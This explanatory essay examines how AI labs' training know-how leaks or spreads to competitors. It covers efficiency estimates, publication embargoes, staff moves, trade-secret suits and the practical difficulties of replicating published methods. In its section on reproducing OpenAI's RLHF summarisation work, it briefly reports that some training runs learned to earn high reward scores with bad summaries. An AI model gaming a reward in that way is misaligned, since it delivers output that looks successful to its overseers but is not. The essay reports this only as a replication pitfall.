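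Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated their results to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical amount of training compute for a notable model in 2023. At that scale, the early Transformer improved efficiency 352x, the Chinchilla correction 3.7x and everything else 2.6x, which multiply to about 3,360x. The first two gains depend on scale and make up 88% of the total in logarithmic terms. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the same decade of progress improved efficiency only about 20x.

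The techniques behind both of these big gains are now public, but a group with a few graphics cards got the 20x from them, while a company with a large cluster got something nearer the 3,360x. Small developers can also overlook the next such technique, because it may make a model worse in the small tests they can run. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". A lab that has run the large tests knows which published ideas to ignore, and that knowledge seldom appears in a paper.

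The exact numbers are not very reliable. Ho calls the extrapolation, which covers about five orders of magnitude, heroic. Gundlach and colleagues found little earlier work on how best to scale LSTMs, so better settings might narrow the gap. An earlier version of their paper, which extrapolated to the larger budgets of 2025, put the total above 20,000x.

They may also have missed a third scale-dependent technique, mixture of experts. They assumed it gives a constant 2x gain, but Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two papers that found much larger gains, 7x at 10²² FLOP and 20x at 10²⁰ FLOP. The estimates differ, but in both papers the gain grows with compute. That might be another reason why open developers took 41 months to adopt the design in a leading model, since their own small tests would have shown a smaller gain.

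### How fast do methods improve?

If r in the formula above is small, even a long-kept secret gives a lab little advantage. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes argues that r is very small. He thinks that better learning methods, excluding the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction, have improved efficiency by less than 10x since 2018, or about 1.3x a year. He allows up to 3x for mixture of experts, 1.5x for several smaller changes that Gundlach and colleagues examined, and 2x for newer ones that they didn't.

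Amodei's 4x a year would compound to about 16,000x over seven years, which Byrnes finds absurd. He suspects double counting. Suppose a lab uses 60% of its chips' top speed, then buys more chips, and the extra traffic between them lowers utilisation to 40%. If its engineers get utilisation back to 60%, they have made a real 1.5x improvement, but they have only restored the earlier level. Anyone who multiplies that 1.5x by the growth in compute counts the same gain twice. A follower that can't do this engineering would still need 1.5 times as many chips for the same run.

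One commenter on Byrnes's essay pointed out that Amodei had offered 4x as the rate in 2025 and hadn't claimed it for all seven years. Byrnes accepted the correction but doubted that progress had been much slower in 2020, when there were more easy gains to find. Another commenter counted more than 40 innovations, compared with the handful that Gundlach and colleagues tested, and estimated that one innovation, the Muon optimiser, was worth about 2x on its own. Hans Gundlach replied that many of the innovations came after 2023, when the paper's coverage ends. The commenter's examples came from papers by DeepSeek and Moonshot, so they raise the estimate of progress without adding to the part that closed labs keep secret.

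The same commenter gave the best example of a possible secret. DeepMind's Gopher, trained in 2020, matched two open model families from 2023, Cerebras-GPT and Pythia, on a common-sense test with roughly a tenth of the compute, even though DeepMind hadn't yet corrected the balance between parameters and training text. No method in the Gopher paper obviously explains the difference. Byrnes suggested that the training data might explain it. Gopher's data included 2.1 terabytes of books, about 20 times as much as in the public dataset used for the other two. He granted that private tuning was also possible, and nobody in the discussion could rule out either explanation.

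Data can produce gains of that size. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), Patel and Han trained small models on each combination of public training recipes and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the newer data reduced the compute needed by 12x and the newer recipes by 3.7x. Together they reduced it by 1.57x a year, or about 15x over the six years. Patel and Han warn that careful filtering may matter less for large models, which have room to learn from poorer text. Still, a developer using only public material could have achieved the full 15x reduction.

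#### Why some estimates reach 60x a year

Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, got a far higher rate by measuring how quickly the training compute needed for a given ability falls after a model first reaches it. He set thresholds five points apart on an index of general ability and measured how fast the lowest training compute used to reach each one fell between 2023 and 2025. The median rate across the thresholds was 16x a year. An average that gave more weight to the thresholds with better data was close to 60x.

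For example, the Chinese company Alibaba released Qwen3-30B-A3B seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B. The newer model beat the older one with about a tenth of the training compute, which is equivalent to a 40-fold drop in compute per year.

The usual figure before this was 3x a year, which Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 from models released between 2012 and 2023. They measured how well models predicted text after pretraining. Ho told MIT CSAIL that this approach didn't cover tasks like coding and mathematics, which developers can tune models to perform. Scher's index includes such tasks, so his rate also reflects later stages of training, including reasoning training. It also reflects distillation, because Scher deliberately included distilled models without counting the compute used for the models they learned from.

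The difference also reflects factors other than progress in training. Reasoning models do more computation while answering, which Scher's method doesn't count, and developers have had more chance to tune newer models to the benchmarks. The method also selects the model with the lowest estimated training compute, so a single estimate that is too low can set the trend. The rates for individual thresholds ranged from 2x to 30,000x a year.

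One critic argued that Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B inflated the estimate because their developers had used unusually large amounts of compute. When Scher removed both models, the weighted average fell to 44x and the median stayed at 16x. The critic withdrew that objection but still thought the method exaggerated progress. Scher settled on an estimate of 20x and gave an 80% chance that the true rate was between 2x and 200x.

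Each of these rates implies a different value for a secret that a lab keeps for six months:

| Estimate | What it covers | Rate per year | Value of a six-month secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byrnes | Learning methods since 2018, without the Transformer and Chinchilla | 1.3x | 1.1x |
| Patel and Han | Public recipes and data, small models | 1.57x | 1.3x |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Published methods, 2012–2023, extrapolated to large models | 2.1x | 1.4x |
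| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 3x | 1.7x |
| Amodei | Methods and use of hardware, 2025 | 4x | 2x |
| Epoch AI (Ho's best guess) | All training, including reasoning | 10x | 3.2x |
| Scher | Catching up with an existing model | 16x to 60x | 4x to 7.7x |

The last row's figure is too high for this purpose because distillation lets other labs catch up with little compute but doesn't help the lab in front. In the other rows, a six-month secret is worth between 1.1x and about 3x. A well-funded company can make up for that disadvantage by renting more chips, but a university might not be able to do the project at all.

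### What people inside the labs know

The length of the delay, d, is harder to estimate than the rate, because labs don't disclose which techniques they are withholding. In *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, Buck and Anders of the safety research group Redwood Research guessed that inside information is about as useful as being able to see 2.5 months ahead. Lab staff they asked gave similar answers. They ranked algorithms and model design as historically the least important kind of inside knowledge. They also doubted that the labs have "that much secret sauce", since open-weight models are close behind despite having less compute and worse data.

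The 2.5-month figure can't be used directly as d in the formula, because Buck and Anders were judging how useful the information is for making AI safe, to a researcher who already hears a lot of gossip from lab staff. A trick that halves the cost of training might be worthless to that researcher but very valuable to an open developer with no such contacts.

The exceptions Buck and Anders give include some of the most valuable techniques of recent years. Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic knew the Chinchilla result before DeepMind published it, so a saving that Gundlach and colleagues put at 3.7x for large models was secret for a time. OpenAI had an early form of reasoning training, the rumoured Q*, by November 2023, ten months before it released o1's preview. DeepSeek's R1 arrived four months after the preview, so the delay was about 14 months if counted from Q*. Buck and Anders heard that OpenAI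 had wrongly assumed its competitors already knew the method. They suspect fewer secrets of this importance exist now, though they expect a lab that pulls far ahead to become more secretive.

Readers of the essay disputed the evidence from open-weight models. One argued that these models are much further behind outside coding and computer tasks, and that their developers are less careful to keep test questions out of the training data. That reader still agreed that the labs have few secrets, and attributed their lead mostly to compute. Another thought that reading a lab's internal documents would be much less useful than working there, because employees can run their own experiments and question the people who ran earlier ones. In that case, a lab would keep some of its advantage even if it published everything.

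Buck and Anders also concede that distillation weakens their argument. Open-weight developers have probably trained on large amounts of output from closed models, so their methods may be further behind than their scores are.

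## By what routes does know-how leave a lab?

Know-how leaves a lab when the lab publishes papers or code, when researchers change jobs, and when competitors can see from a successful product which ideas are worth pursuing. The leading labs now publish less than they used to, but they have much less control over what departing staff remember or what outsiders can infer than over what they publish.

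### Papers

Google used to publish many of its most valuable methods. In 2004 it described how it split huge computing jobs across thousands of machines, and in 2017 its researchers published the Transformer. *Google shared AI knowledge with the world until ChatGPT caught up* (Washington Post, 2023) reports that Google's head of AI, Jeff Dean, told staff in February 2023 that OpenAI had kept up with Google by reading its papers. OpenAI had launched ChatGPT three months earlier, and Dean's researchers had published nearly 500 studies since 2019.

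A good paper saves other developers the search for a model's design and training settings, such as how much text to process at once. Cottier looked closely at nine large language models in the Rethink Priorities case studies, and the developers of all nine had described both. He estimates that publishing every setting cuts the compute needed to replicate a model like GPT-3 by 8%, with a range of 1 to 20%. For GPT-3 that comes to about $440,000, far less than the threefold saving from the Chinchilla paper was worth.

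### Code

Training a model of GPT-3's size takes special software because the model doesn't fit on one chip. Its 175 billion parameters take up 350 GB as 16-bit numbers. During training, the chips also store the latest correction to each parameter and the optimiser's records of earlier corrections. A common set-up needs about 16 bytes per parameter in total, or 2.8 terabytes, which would fill the memory of 35 chips with 80 GB each before they processed any text.

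Two free programs made it manageable for outsiders to split training across many chips. Nvidia's Megatron-LM, released in September 2019, divides the large multiplications inside each layer among the chips. It began as the code for an 8-billion-parameter Nvidia model based on GPT-2. OpenAI never released the software it used to train GPT-3, but Nvidia's engineers later extended Megatron-LM to handle models that large. Microsoft's DeepSpeed divides the optimiser's state among the chips, so that no chip has to hold all of it.

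Cottier found Megatron-LM in the code behind five of the models he studied, usually together with DeepSpeed:

| Model | Developer | Megatron-LM | DeepSpeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jurassic-1-Jumbo | AI21 Labs, a company that sells access to language models | Yes | Yes |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | Nvidia and Microsoft | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | EleutherAI | Yes | Yes |
| OPT-175B | Meta | Yes | Apparently not |
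| BLOOM | BigScience, a research collaboration | Yes | Yes |

Even Meta, which had plenty of engineers, built on Nvidia's code, though experienced teams gained less from public code. Cottier estimated that if OpenAI had released its GPT-3 training code, Meta would have saved about two weeks, compared with two months for EleutherAI. He was 90% confident that code released a year or more after a model saves the top labs no more than a month, because they already have their own code.

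Aaron Gokaslan, one of the Brown students who copied GPT-2, said that with Megatron-LM and enough money, a high school student could do the same. EleutherAI's Sid Black found both programs frustrating and slow to adapt, though he was glad to have them. Teams using the code needed less skill but still had to find the chips.

### People

Researchers who change jobs take their knowledge of their former employer's unpublished methods with them. According to Zeki Data, which tracks 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten AI companies, 25% of those who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026 went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI (Nolan, 2026, *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*). Noam Shazeer, who proposed multi-query attention and later helped lead Google's Gemini models, moved to OpenAI in June 2026. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, left for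 Anthropic within a day of Shazeer's move, and two other AlphaFold researchers soon followed.

Most of these moves take knowledge from one rich company to another, but open developers benefit too. Arthur Mensch, who co-wrote the Chinchilla paper at DeepMind, co-founded Mistral, which made Mixtral. In 2022–23 DeepMind accounted for 49% of AI hiring across Europe, Africa and the Middle East, but by 2025–26 its share was down to 18.6%. Mistral has been one of the main beneficiaries, according to Nolan.

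It is hard to measure how much know-how moves with any one person. Geoffrey Irving left OpenAI for DeepMind in October 2019, and DeepMind began scaling up its language models soon after. Irving told Cottier that the team wanted the models for AI safety research, and that GPT-3 later gave the project "an organizational push". Cottier couldn't tell whether that push came from inside knowledge of GPT-3, the published paper or the publicity that followed.

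People can also reveal a project without changing jobs. In 2020 a journalist described a secret OpenAI project that combined text and images, apparently an early version of the image generator DALL-E. OpenAI announced DALL-E 11 months later.

### The news that something works

Sometimes a follower mainly needs to know that an expensive idea is worth trying. GPT-3 told other developers that, and Cottier tried to work out how much earlier it came than they would have expected. The average trend in training compute pointed to June 2022, 25 months after the GPT-3 paper. Allowing for ambitious projects, which often use ten times as much compute as the trend, gave a date only two months after the paper. A researcher who had trained large models thought GPT-3 had moved other labs forward by about a year. Cottier gave these estimates weights of 30%, 50% and 20%:

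0.3 × 25 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.2 × 12 ≈ 11 months

The result depends heavily on the weights because the individual estimates differ by almost two years. Cottier's best guess is that knowing about GPT-3 sped up DeepMind's and Google's work on large language models by six months (range: 1 to 18 months).

OpenAI tried to limit the excitement by writing a restrained paper that discussed the model's weaknesses. Interest took off only when people with access to OpenAI's online service began posting demonstrations on Twitter. A company can't sell access to a model without revealing how well it works, even if it keeps the recipe secret. OpenAI had the same problem later with o1, which DeepSeek nearly matched without a published recipe.

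### How small releases add up

Cottier uses the term "diffusion cascade" for the way these routes combine. At first, only one developer has all the knowledge and resources needed to build a certain model. Other developers then release their own partial results, which together provide what others were missing, so nobody has to publish the whole method.

OpenAI's paper described the design of GPT-3, Nvidia supplied code for training a model like it, and EleutherAI's unfunded volunteers assembled the Pile, a large public collection of text. Meta used the design, the code and part of the Pile to train OPT-175B. French research agencies paid for €3 million of computing on a public supercomputer to train BLOOM. By mid-2022, someone starting a replication could download most of what a team in 2020 would have had to write or collect itself, and mainly needed chips and people who could run them.

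A lab therefore gains little by holding back just one item. To stop a cascade, it would also have to hide its datasets, its software, how it divides work among its chips and, ideally, the model's existence. But the cascade around GPT-3 took two years, and Cottier doubts that the releases helped DeepMind and Google much, since both already had better models by then.

### Later and fewer papers

The simplest way for a lab to slow the spread of its know-how is to publish later. Cottier estimates that OpenAI delayed publishing GPT-3 by four months. He guesses that training finished in October 2019, seven months before the paper came out, and allows three months for testing and writing. An OpenAI employee confirmed that the company had held the paper back, but added that "it's months, it doesn't really count". DeepMind trained Gopher in November and December 2020 and described it a year later,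 so the same three-month allowance gives a delay of nine months.

These were decisions about single models, but in 2023 Google made delay a general policy. It let its researchers release a paper only after it had a chance to use the findings in its products, according to Fox Business' *Google, OpenAI to restrict public AI research releases as competition heats up*. By April 2025 DeepMind had added a stricter internal review and a six-month embargo on strategically sensitive papers about generative AI. A DeepMind researcher told the Financial Times that it was impossible to imagine the lab publishing the Transformer paper today, according to Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models*.

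Dean and Shazeer, both then at Google, explained the new approach in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Dean said that Google still publishes many techniques openly, puts others into its products before deciding whether to publish them in full or only in outline, and might never publish those it considers most critical. Shazeer said he did not regret the Transformer paper, partly because Google had needed to see other companies succeed to recognise the size of the opportunity.

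A six-month embargo holds followers back only temporarily. The techniques that Google never publishes could matter more, but outsiders can't count them.

### Trade-secret law

A lab can also sue to protect a trade secret, which is information that is valuable because others don't have it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. To win, the lab must prove that someone obtained the information by improper means. According to Bloomberg Law's *AI Will Force Trade Secret Calculus Shift, Escalate Tactics* (2026), it is legal to work out a method by taking a product apart or piecing together public information. That covers much of what developers do when they reconstruct a lab's methods from papers and hints.

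In August 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI sued a former researcher, Xuechen Li, alleging that Li had admitted stealing secrets about its Grok model to take to OpenAI. The next month it also sued OpenAI, citing eight employees who had left for OpenAI around the same time. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case against OpenAI in February 2026 because xAI hadn't shown any misconduct by OpenAI itself.

xAI tried again with new details about how OpenAI had recruited Li. In June the judge dismissed the case a second time and didn't allow xAI to amend its complaint again. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) reports her reasoning that asking recruits about past projects is a routine part of hiring, not encouragement to steal. Otherwise, employers could face a lawsuit whenever they asked about a candidate's previous work.

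Li's legal position was much worse than OpenAI's. In February Li faced a criminal case as well as xAI's lawsuit, and anything Li said in one could be used in the other, according to the law firm Beck Reed Riden. An engineer who copies files takes a serious legal risk, much larger than that of a company that hires people for their experience. The ruling doesn't let a company knowingly use a competitor's secrets, but the competitor has to find evidence that the company did so.

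### Why ideas are harder to guard than weights

A lab can lock a model's weights away on a few secured servers, and they make a very large file. The idea behind multi-query attention, by contrast, fits in a sentence. The research organisation RAND studied this problem in a report of July 2026, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues' *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*. They describe four properties that affect how easily an idea can leak:

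- Size: one person can memorise a short idea, but not a training system with tens of thousands of lines of code.
- Access: a technique that many engineers need for their work is harder to contain than one known to a small team.
- Location: the same recipe may exist in code, documents, slides and people's heads, and each needs different protection.
- Visibility: outsiders can see that a model reasons before it answers, but a subtle training trick may leave no trace.

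Experts at RAND's workshop thought that even an idea as important as the Transformer's attention mechanism could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways to obtain such ideas. The 20 experts they consulted rated human routes, such as careless conversation, as highly feasible even for the least capable adversaries. These ratings are a small group's opinions, not a count of actual leaks, but they fit with what Buck and Anders reported about gossip between labs.

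RAND's main remedy is to limit knowledge of a complete method to a few people. RAND sets out five levels of protection. The lowest two are mostly ordinary good practice, and the third adds formal secrecy classifications and monitoring for disloyal staff. The top two are meant to stop capable governments, and would require isolated buildings, intensive background checks and restrictions on travel, remote work and communication. These restrictions would also slow the lab's own progress, because researchers who can't talk freely find it harder to build on each other's work.

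A thief can use stolen model weights immediately, but a training recipe is useful only to someone with enough chips, data and engineers, as EleutherAI found with GPT-3's published design. A developer who has those can use the recipe for every later model.

#### What Anthropic removed from METR's report

Anthropic also treats some information about its progress as worth protecting. In 2026 METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, studied how much AI was speeding up the company's research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of what it saw, which includes data on pretraining, reinforcement learning and training compute, and the test scores of unreleased models.

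METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic describes its redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR found it hard to describe some of the removed material without revealing it.

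If Anthropic is right about the risk, internal results may help a competitor even without the full method, much as GPT-3's results did. Outsiders can't check whether it is right, and Anthropic also has commercial reasons to keep the data private. METR said that there were redactions and identified which of its conclusions depended on them, so readers know where evidence is missing.

### Why companies still publish

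Secrecy can make hiring harder. Cottier thinks labs describe their methods partly because good researchers want recognition for work that others can check and reproduce. Detailed papers also make a lab's results more believable. DeepMind hired about 12 researchers and engineers for each one who left in the second quarter of 2023, but only about two in the third quarter of 2026. Zeki's researchers suggest that the lab's stricter publication rules contributed to the drop.

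Those rules can't be the main explanation for where people go. Anthropic, which doesn't disclose its compute multipliers, hired 22 people for every one who left in 2025. Current and former DeepMind staff told Nolan about large cash offers, low morale and the appeal of shares in companies about to go public. Researchers seem willing to accept secrecy if the job is attractive enough in other ways.

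Some companies make more money when others can train models. Megatron-LM makes Nvidia's chips easier to use, so Nvidia had good reason to give the code away. Keeping the trained Megatron model private also made commercial sense, because customers who downloaded it might not have bought chips to train their own. According to Gokaslan, Google lent its chips to the Brown students who copied GPT-2 partly because it wanted more published research that used its chips. CoreWeave, which supplied EleutherAI's GPUs, wanted to test its machines and learn what customers would need to train large models.

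Some groups publish their work because the leading developers keep theirs secret. The developers of GPT-NeoX-20B, OPT-175B and BLOOM all said that researchers needed better access to large models. In 2022 Cottier predicted, with 70% confidence, that the top three developers would become more secretive each year. He also expected other groups to keep publishing in response for at least five years. So far he has been broadly right, at least about Google, and companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot now release much stronger models than volunteer groups did.

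### Do these routes favour followers?

Leading labs can also learn from their followers. In April 2026 Epoch AI argued that this is one reason copying does little to help a developer with a tenth of a leading lab's compute. The richest labs read the public literature and hire from universities and smaller companies. A junior researcher earns around $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. A follower who learned a new method on the day of its release would still need perhaps three months for a training run, while the lab moved further ahead.

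Evidence such as Google's use of EAGLE-3 suggests that know-how flows both ways. The exchange favours the labs, though. When DeepSeek publishes a technique, every lab can read about it that day, but DeepSeek may have to wait six months for a DeepMind paper and may never see the most valuable methods.

But this argument is about who leads and doesn't address how long followers need to reproduce a particular result. A shared pool of methods can leave the leader just as far ahead and still let followers get each technique much sooner than they would have found it alone.

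A rough calculation suggests that compute matters more than secrecy here. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a threefold yearly gain from better methods and fivefold yearly growth in the training compute of frontier models. Together these make 15x a year. Suppose a follower always has a tenth of the lab's compute but learns every method immediately. It then reaches the lab's current level after

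log(10) / log(15) ≈ 0.85 years

or about ten months. If it learns every method six months late, it needs another 3^0.5, or 1.7 times, as much effective compute, and the wait rises to about 12.6 months. On these assumptions, the shortage of compute costs the follower ten months and the six months of secrecy cost less than three.

Open-weight models are only about four months behind on average, according to Epoch AI, so the calculation must leave something out. The tenfold gap is in total compute spending, and open developers' individual training runs haven't fallen as far behind. Followers can also use distillation, which Epoch AI thinks explains how they keep up more convincingly than copied methods do.

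## Why is a published method still hard to reproduce?

A developer can have a lab's paper and enough chips and still fail to get the lab's result. Scientists in other fields have the same trouble, and a common explanation is tacit knowledge, the know-how that practitioners haven't written down. In AI, much of the missing knowledge would have been easy to write down, but researchers leave out settings, make mistakes, or don't realise that a detail matters.

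### Lasers that nobody could build from a paper

The best-known evidence for tacit knowledge comes from the TEA laser, a gas laser that works at normal air pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory announced it in early 1970, after keeping it secret for two years. The equipment cost no more than about £2,000, and someone who had already built the simplest version could make another in a few days. For *The TEA Set* (1974), the sociologist Harry Collins interviewed scientists at seven British laboratories that had built or were trying to build the laser, and at five North American laboratories that had helped them.

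None of the people Collins spoke to had built the laser from written sources alone, though several had tried. Those who succeeded had visited or phoned a laboratory with a working laser, or had sent staff to one or received staff from one. Collins also heard of two attempts to learn from someone who knew all the details but had never built a laser, and both failed.

Some of the gaps were deliberate. One member of the Canadian laboratory said that a published article is "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". Other scientists answered visitors' questions but volunteered nothing. Sometimes, though, the experts didn't know what mattered. One laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the electrodes needed very precise machining. A second laboratory found them impossible to make. A third filed its electrodes roughly to shape, a fourth used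 lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both laboratories' lasers worked. Collins estimates that better cooperation would have saved perhaps six months and £2,000.

The laser study supports a weaker claim than the one Collins draws from it, that all knowledge depends partly on tacit rules which people may be unable to write down even in principle. Collins acknowledges that he chose a field that suited the argument, because it was new and much of the skill was visible in the equipment. He also accepts that someone could reinvent the laser without reading about it. Even so, physicists in the West first repeated some Russian measurements of sapphire in 1999, about 20 years after the originals. In *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, Collins (2001) attributes at least part of that delay to missing tacit knowledge.

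Software avoids some of these problems. Collins and Evans, in *Tacit Knowledge, Replication, Expertise, and Democracy*, describe a bodily kind of tacit knowledge that scientists need to build and handle equipment. Running a program doesn't require that skill, and a copy of a program is identical to the original. But a lab's paper only describes the method. Readers have to turn the description into code, choose any settings it leaves out, and run the result on their own machines with their own data. They also have to judge whether a run that looks odd is failing.

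### A recipe with steps missing

DeepSeek's R1 paper of January 2025 described how the company used reinforcement learning to teach a model to reason. DeepSeek also tried the method on Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters. The trained model scored 47% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. In *DAPO*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) started from the same model and used the same basic algorithm, but reached only 30%. They work at the Chinese company ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong, so they weren't short of skill or chips.

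The algorithm, called GRPO, works by comparing answers. In the team's set-up, the model answers each question 16 times and gets a reward of 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. The algorithm converts each reward into an "advantage":

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

If 4 of the 16 answers are right, the average reward is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.87. Each right answer then has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. Training makes the tokens in the right answers more likely and those in the wrong answers less likely, in proportion to the advantage.

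The team studied its failed run and made four changes:

- Let rare tokens become more likely. The algorithm stops raising a token's probability once it reaches 1.2 times the old value. That is no limit at all for a token at 90%, but a token at 1% can only get to 1.2%. The model therefore kept reinforcing its favourite wordings until its answers were nearly identical. The team raised the limit to 1.28.
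- Replace questions that teach nothing. If all 16 answers are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero. This happened more often as the model improved, so each batch contained fewer useful questions. The team kept drawing new questions until all 512 in the batch had a mixture of right and wrong answers.
- Count every token equally. The original algorithm gives each answer the same weight, so a token in a 10,000-token answer counts a tenth as much as one in a 1,000-token answer. The model learned too little from long, careful reasoning, and training did too little to discourage long stretches of gibberish.
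- Be gentler with long answers. The first set-up punished any answer that reached the length limit, even if the reasoning was sound. The team first tried ignoring these answers. It then added a penalty that starts at 16,384 tokens and grows steadily to a full point at 20,480.

The team added the changes one after another, and each row below includes the changes above it:

| Set-up | Score on the 2024 AIME |
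|---|---|
| First attempt | 30% |
| Ignore answers that reach the length limit | 36% |
| Raise the limit for rare tokens | 38% |
| Add the gradual length penalty | 41% |
| Count every token equally | 42% |
| Replace questions that teach nothing | 50% |

The final model beat DeepSeek's 47% with half as many training steps, about two months after R1 came out. The gain from each change is less certain, because it depends on the order in which the changes were added, and one percentage point is less than a third of one of the test's 30 problems. But the team says that equal weighting, which added only one point, also made training more stable.

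Yu and colleagues suspected that DeepSeek's paper left out important details, and they cited several other groups that had struggled to match its results. That is plausible, but DeepSeek may have solved the same problems in other ways. Yu's team also trained on its own set of 17,000 mathematics problems, so differences in data could explain part of the original gap.

### Small details that spoil a copy

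OpenAI's work on summarising Reddit posts, from 2020, was an early success for reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of summaries, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which one they will prefer. Reinforcement learning then trains the summarising model to get high scores from the reward model. More than three years later, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, published the first open reproduction of OpenAI's finding that larger models do better with this training. They list over 20 details that matter, including these:

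- Programs add filler tokens to short texts so that all the texts in a batch have the same length, and training ignores the filler. Many programmers use the end-of-text token as filler. Training then ignores the real endings too, and the model doesn't learn to stop.
- Dropout, a common training technique, randomly switches off parts of a model. The reinforcement learning algorithm has to compare each token's probability before and after an update. With dropout on, the probability changes even when the model hasn't, which spoils the comparison.
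- The reward model's score is meaningful only at the end-of-text token. A summary without one has no valid score, so the program has to give it a fixed score of −1.

A programmer who gets one of these wrong may see no error message and simply end up with a worse model.

OpenAI had released a trained model and some code, which helped. OpenAI's paper gives a spread of 1/(d + 1) for the random starting values in the reward model's last layer, where d is the model's width, but the code uses 1/√(d + 1). If d is 4,096, the second number is 64 times as large. Huang and colleagues treated the paper's formula as a typo and followed the code. The two formulas would agree if the paper's formula is a variance and the code's is a standard deviation, but readers would need the code to be sure.

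Huang and colleagues could only guess at other choices. OpenAI reported training on a million examples, but the dataset had only 116,722 posts, so they assumed OpenAI went through it about 8.6 times.

The team's models with 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters outperformed OpenAI's released model, which has 1.3 billion. An AI judge preferred the best 6.9-billion-parameter model's summaries to human ones nearly 80% of the time. But good instructions didn't guarantee a good result. The team trained each size four times with the same settings and different random seeds. Two of the four runs with the 1-billion-parameter model learned to get high rewards with bad summaries, some of which had no spaces between words. The judge preferred these models' summaries to the human ones less than 20% of the time.

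Much of this knowledge was unwritten only because nobody had needed to write it down. *Replication after Collins* (Brenninkmeijer, Derksen and colleagues, 2026) describes something similar in psychology, where trying to repeat an experiment forces researchers to think about the skill and experience it depends on.

### Mistakes in the original

A developer can also follow a paper exactly and go wrong because the paper contains an error. DeepMind's Chinchilla paper used three methods to work out the best balance between a model's size and the amount of training text. The third fits an equation to the results of more than 400 training runs:

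L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the model's error in predicting text, and N and D are the numbers of parameters and training tokens, as before. E is the error that would remain however large N and D became. A, B, α and β set how quickly the rest of the error shrinks as N and D grow.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, repeated this estimate without training any models. They recovered the results of 240 runs from a chart in DeepMind's paper, reading each run's size and compute from the position of a dot and its error from the dot's colour. They then refitted the equation to these results.

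DeepMind's fit implied training on about 70 tokens per parameter. The new fit gave about 20, which matched DeepMind's other two methods and the ratio it used to train Chinchilla. DeepMind had also reported an implausibly narrow range of uncertainty, 0.454 to 0.455, for one of the key numbers. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that such precision would take about 600,000 training runs.

There were two causes. DeepMind's program averaged the errors over the runs instead of adding them up, which made the search for the best fit stop too early. One of DeepMind's lead researchers confirmed this after the criticism came out. DeepMind also rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28 in the paper, which makes the last term of the equation about 13% too large for a model trained on 100 billion tokens.

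The error probably did little harm, because DeepMind had based Chinchilla on the right ratio. According to the corrected equation, a developer who used 70 tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's scale would need about 17% more compute to get the same result. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) later confirmed the main advice. Still, nobody published a correction to one of the field's best-known papers for two years, even though the check needed no training runs.

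### Keeping a large run going

Even a complete and correct paper doesn't prepare a team for the breakdowns of a large training run. Meta published a 114-page logbook that its on-call engineers kept while training OPT-175B, its copy of GPT-3. *OPT-175B*, a page of notes on Glenn K. Lockwood's website, estimates that the job was running for only 52 to 59% of the two months it took.

Faulty machines caused much of the lost time, but Zhang and colleagues also had to make decisions that GPT-3's published settings didn't cover. When the model's errors shot up, they had to choose which saved copy to go back to. They learned to pick one saved before certain internal values collapsed, and after which others would shrink instead of growing out of control. They also left out parts of the Pile, a public text collection, because these had made a much smaller test model unstable.

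Breakdowns are common in large runs:

| Model | Chips | Interruptions or failures |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-175B | 992 | More than 40 in one two-week period |
| Llama 3 | 16,384 | 466 in 54 days |
| K2, an open-source model with 65 billion parameters | 480 | Almost every week |
| TeleChat2, a Chinese model | Not given | Every 4 days on average |

The first two counts come from a survey, *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024), and the others from the developers' own reports, *LLM360 K2* (2025) and *Technical Report of TeleChat2, TeleChat2.5 and T1* (2025). Llama 3's training stopped about every three hours, and hardware caused 78% of the failures. But per chip, it stopped about a fifth as often as OPT-175B's. Meta had probably become better at running large clusters, although the OPT-175B count covers two weeks that may have been unusually bad.

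One broken chip can stop an entire training run, so the K2 team kept four spare machines ready and saved its progress often. Other developers can take the same precautions, but they need the same machines to copy a lab's whole set-up. A researcher who had trained large models told Cottier that every company's hardware is somewhat different and engineers have to design the training around it.

### Experience, and experiments that cost too much

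Cottier thought a team would need two years of combined experience to build something like GPT-3, including experience in making training efficient and finding bugs in models with billions of parameters. About 40% of the team (range 15 to 60%) would work mainly on infrastructure. These are rough figures based on the teams behind existing models. Few organisations had trained models that large, so there were few places to get the experience, even though two years isn't much when split among several people.

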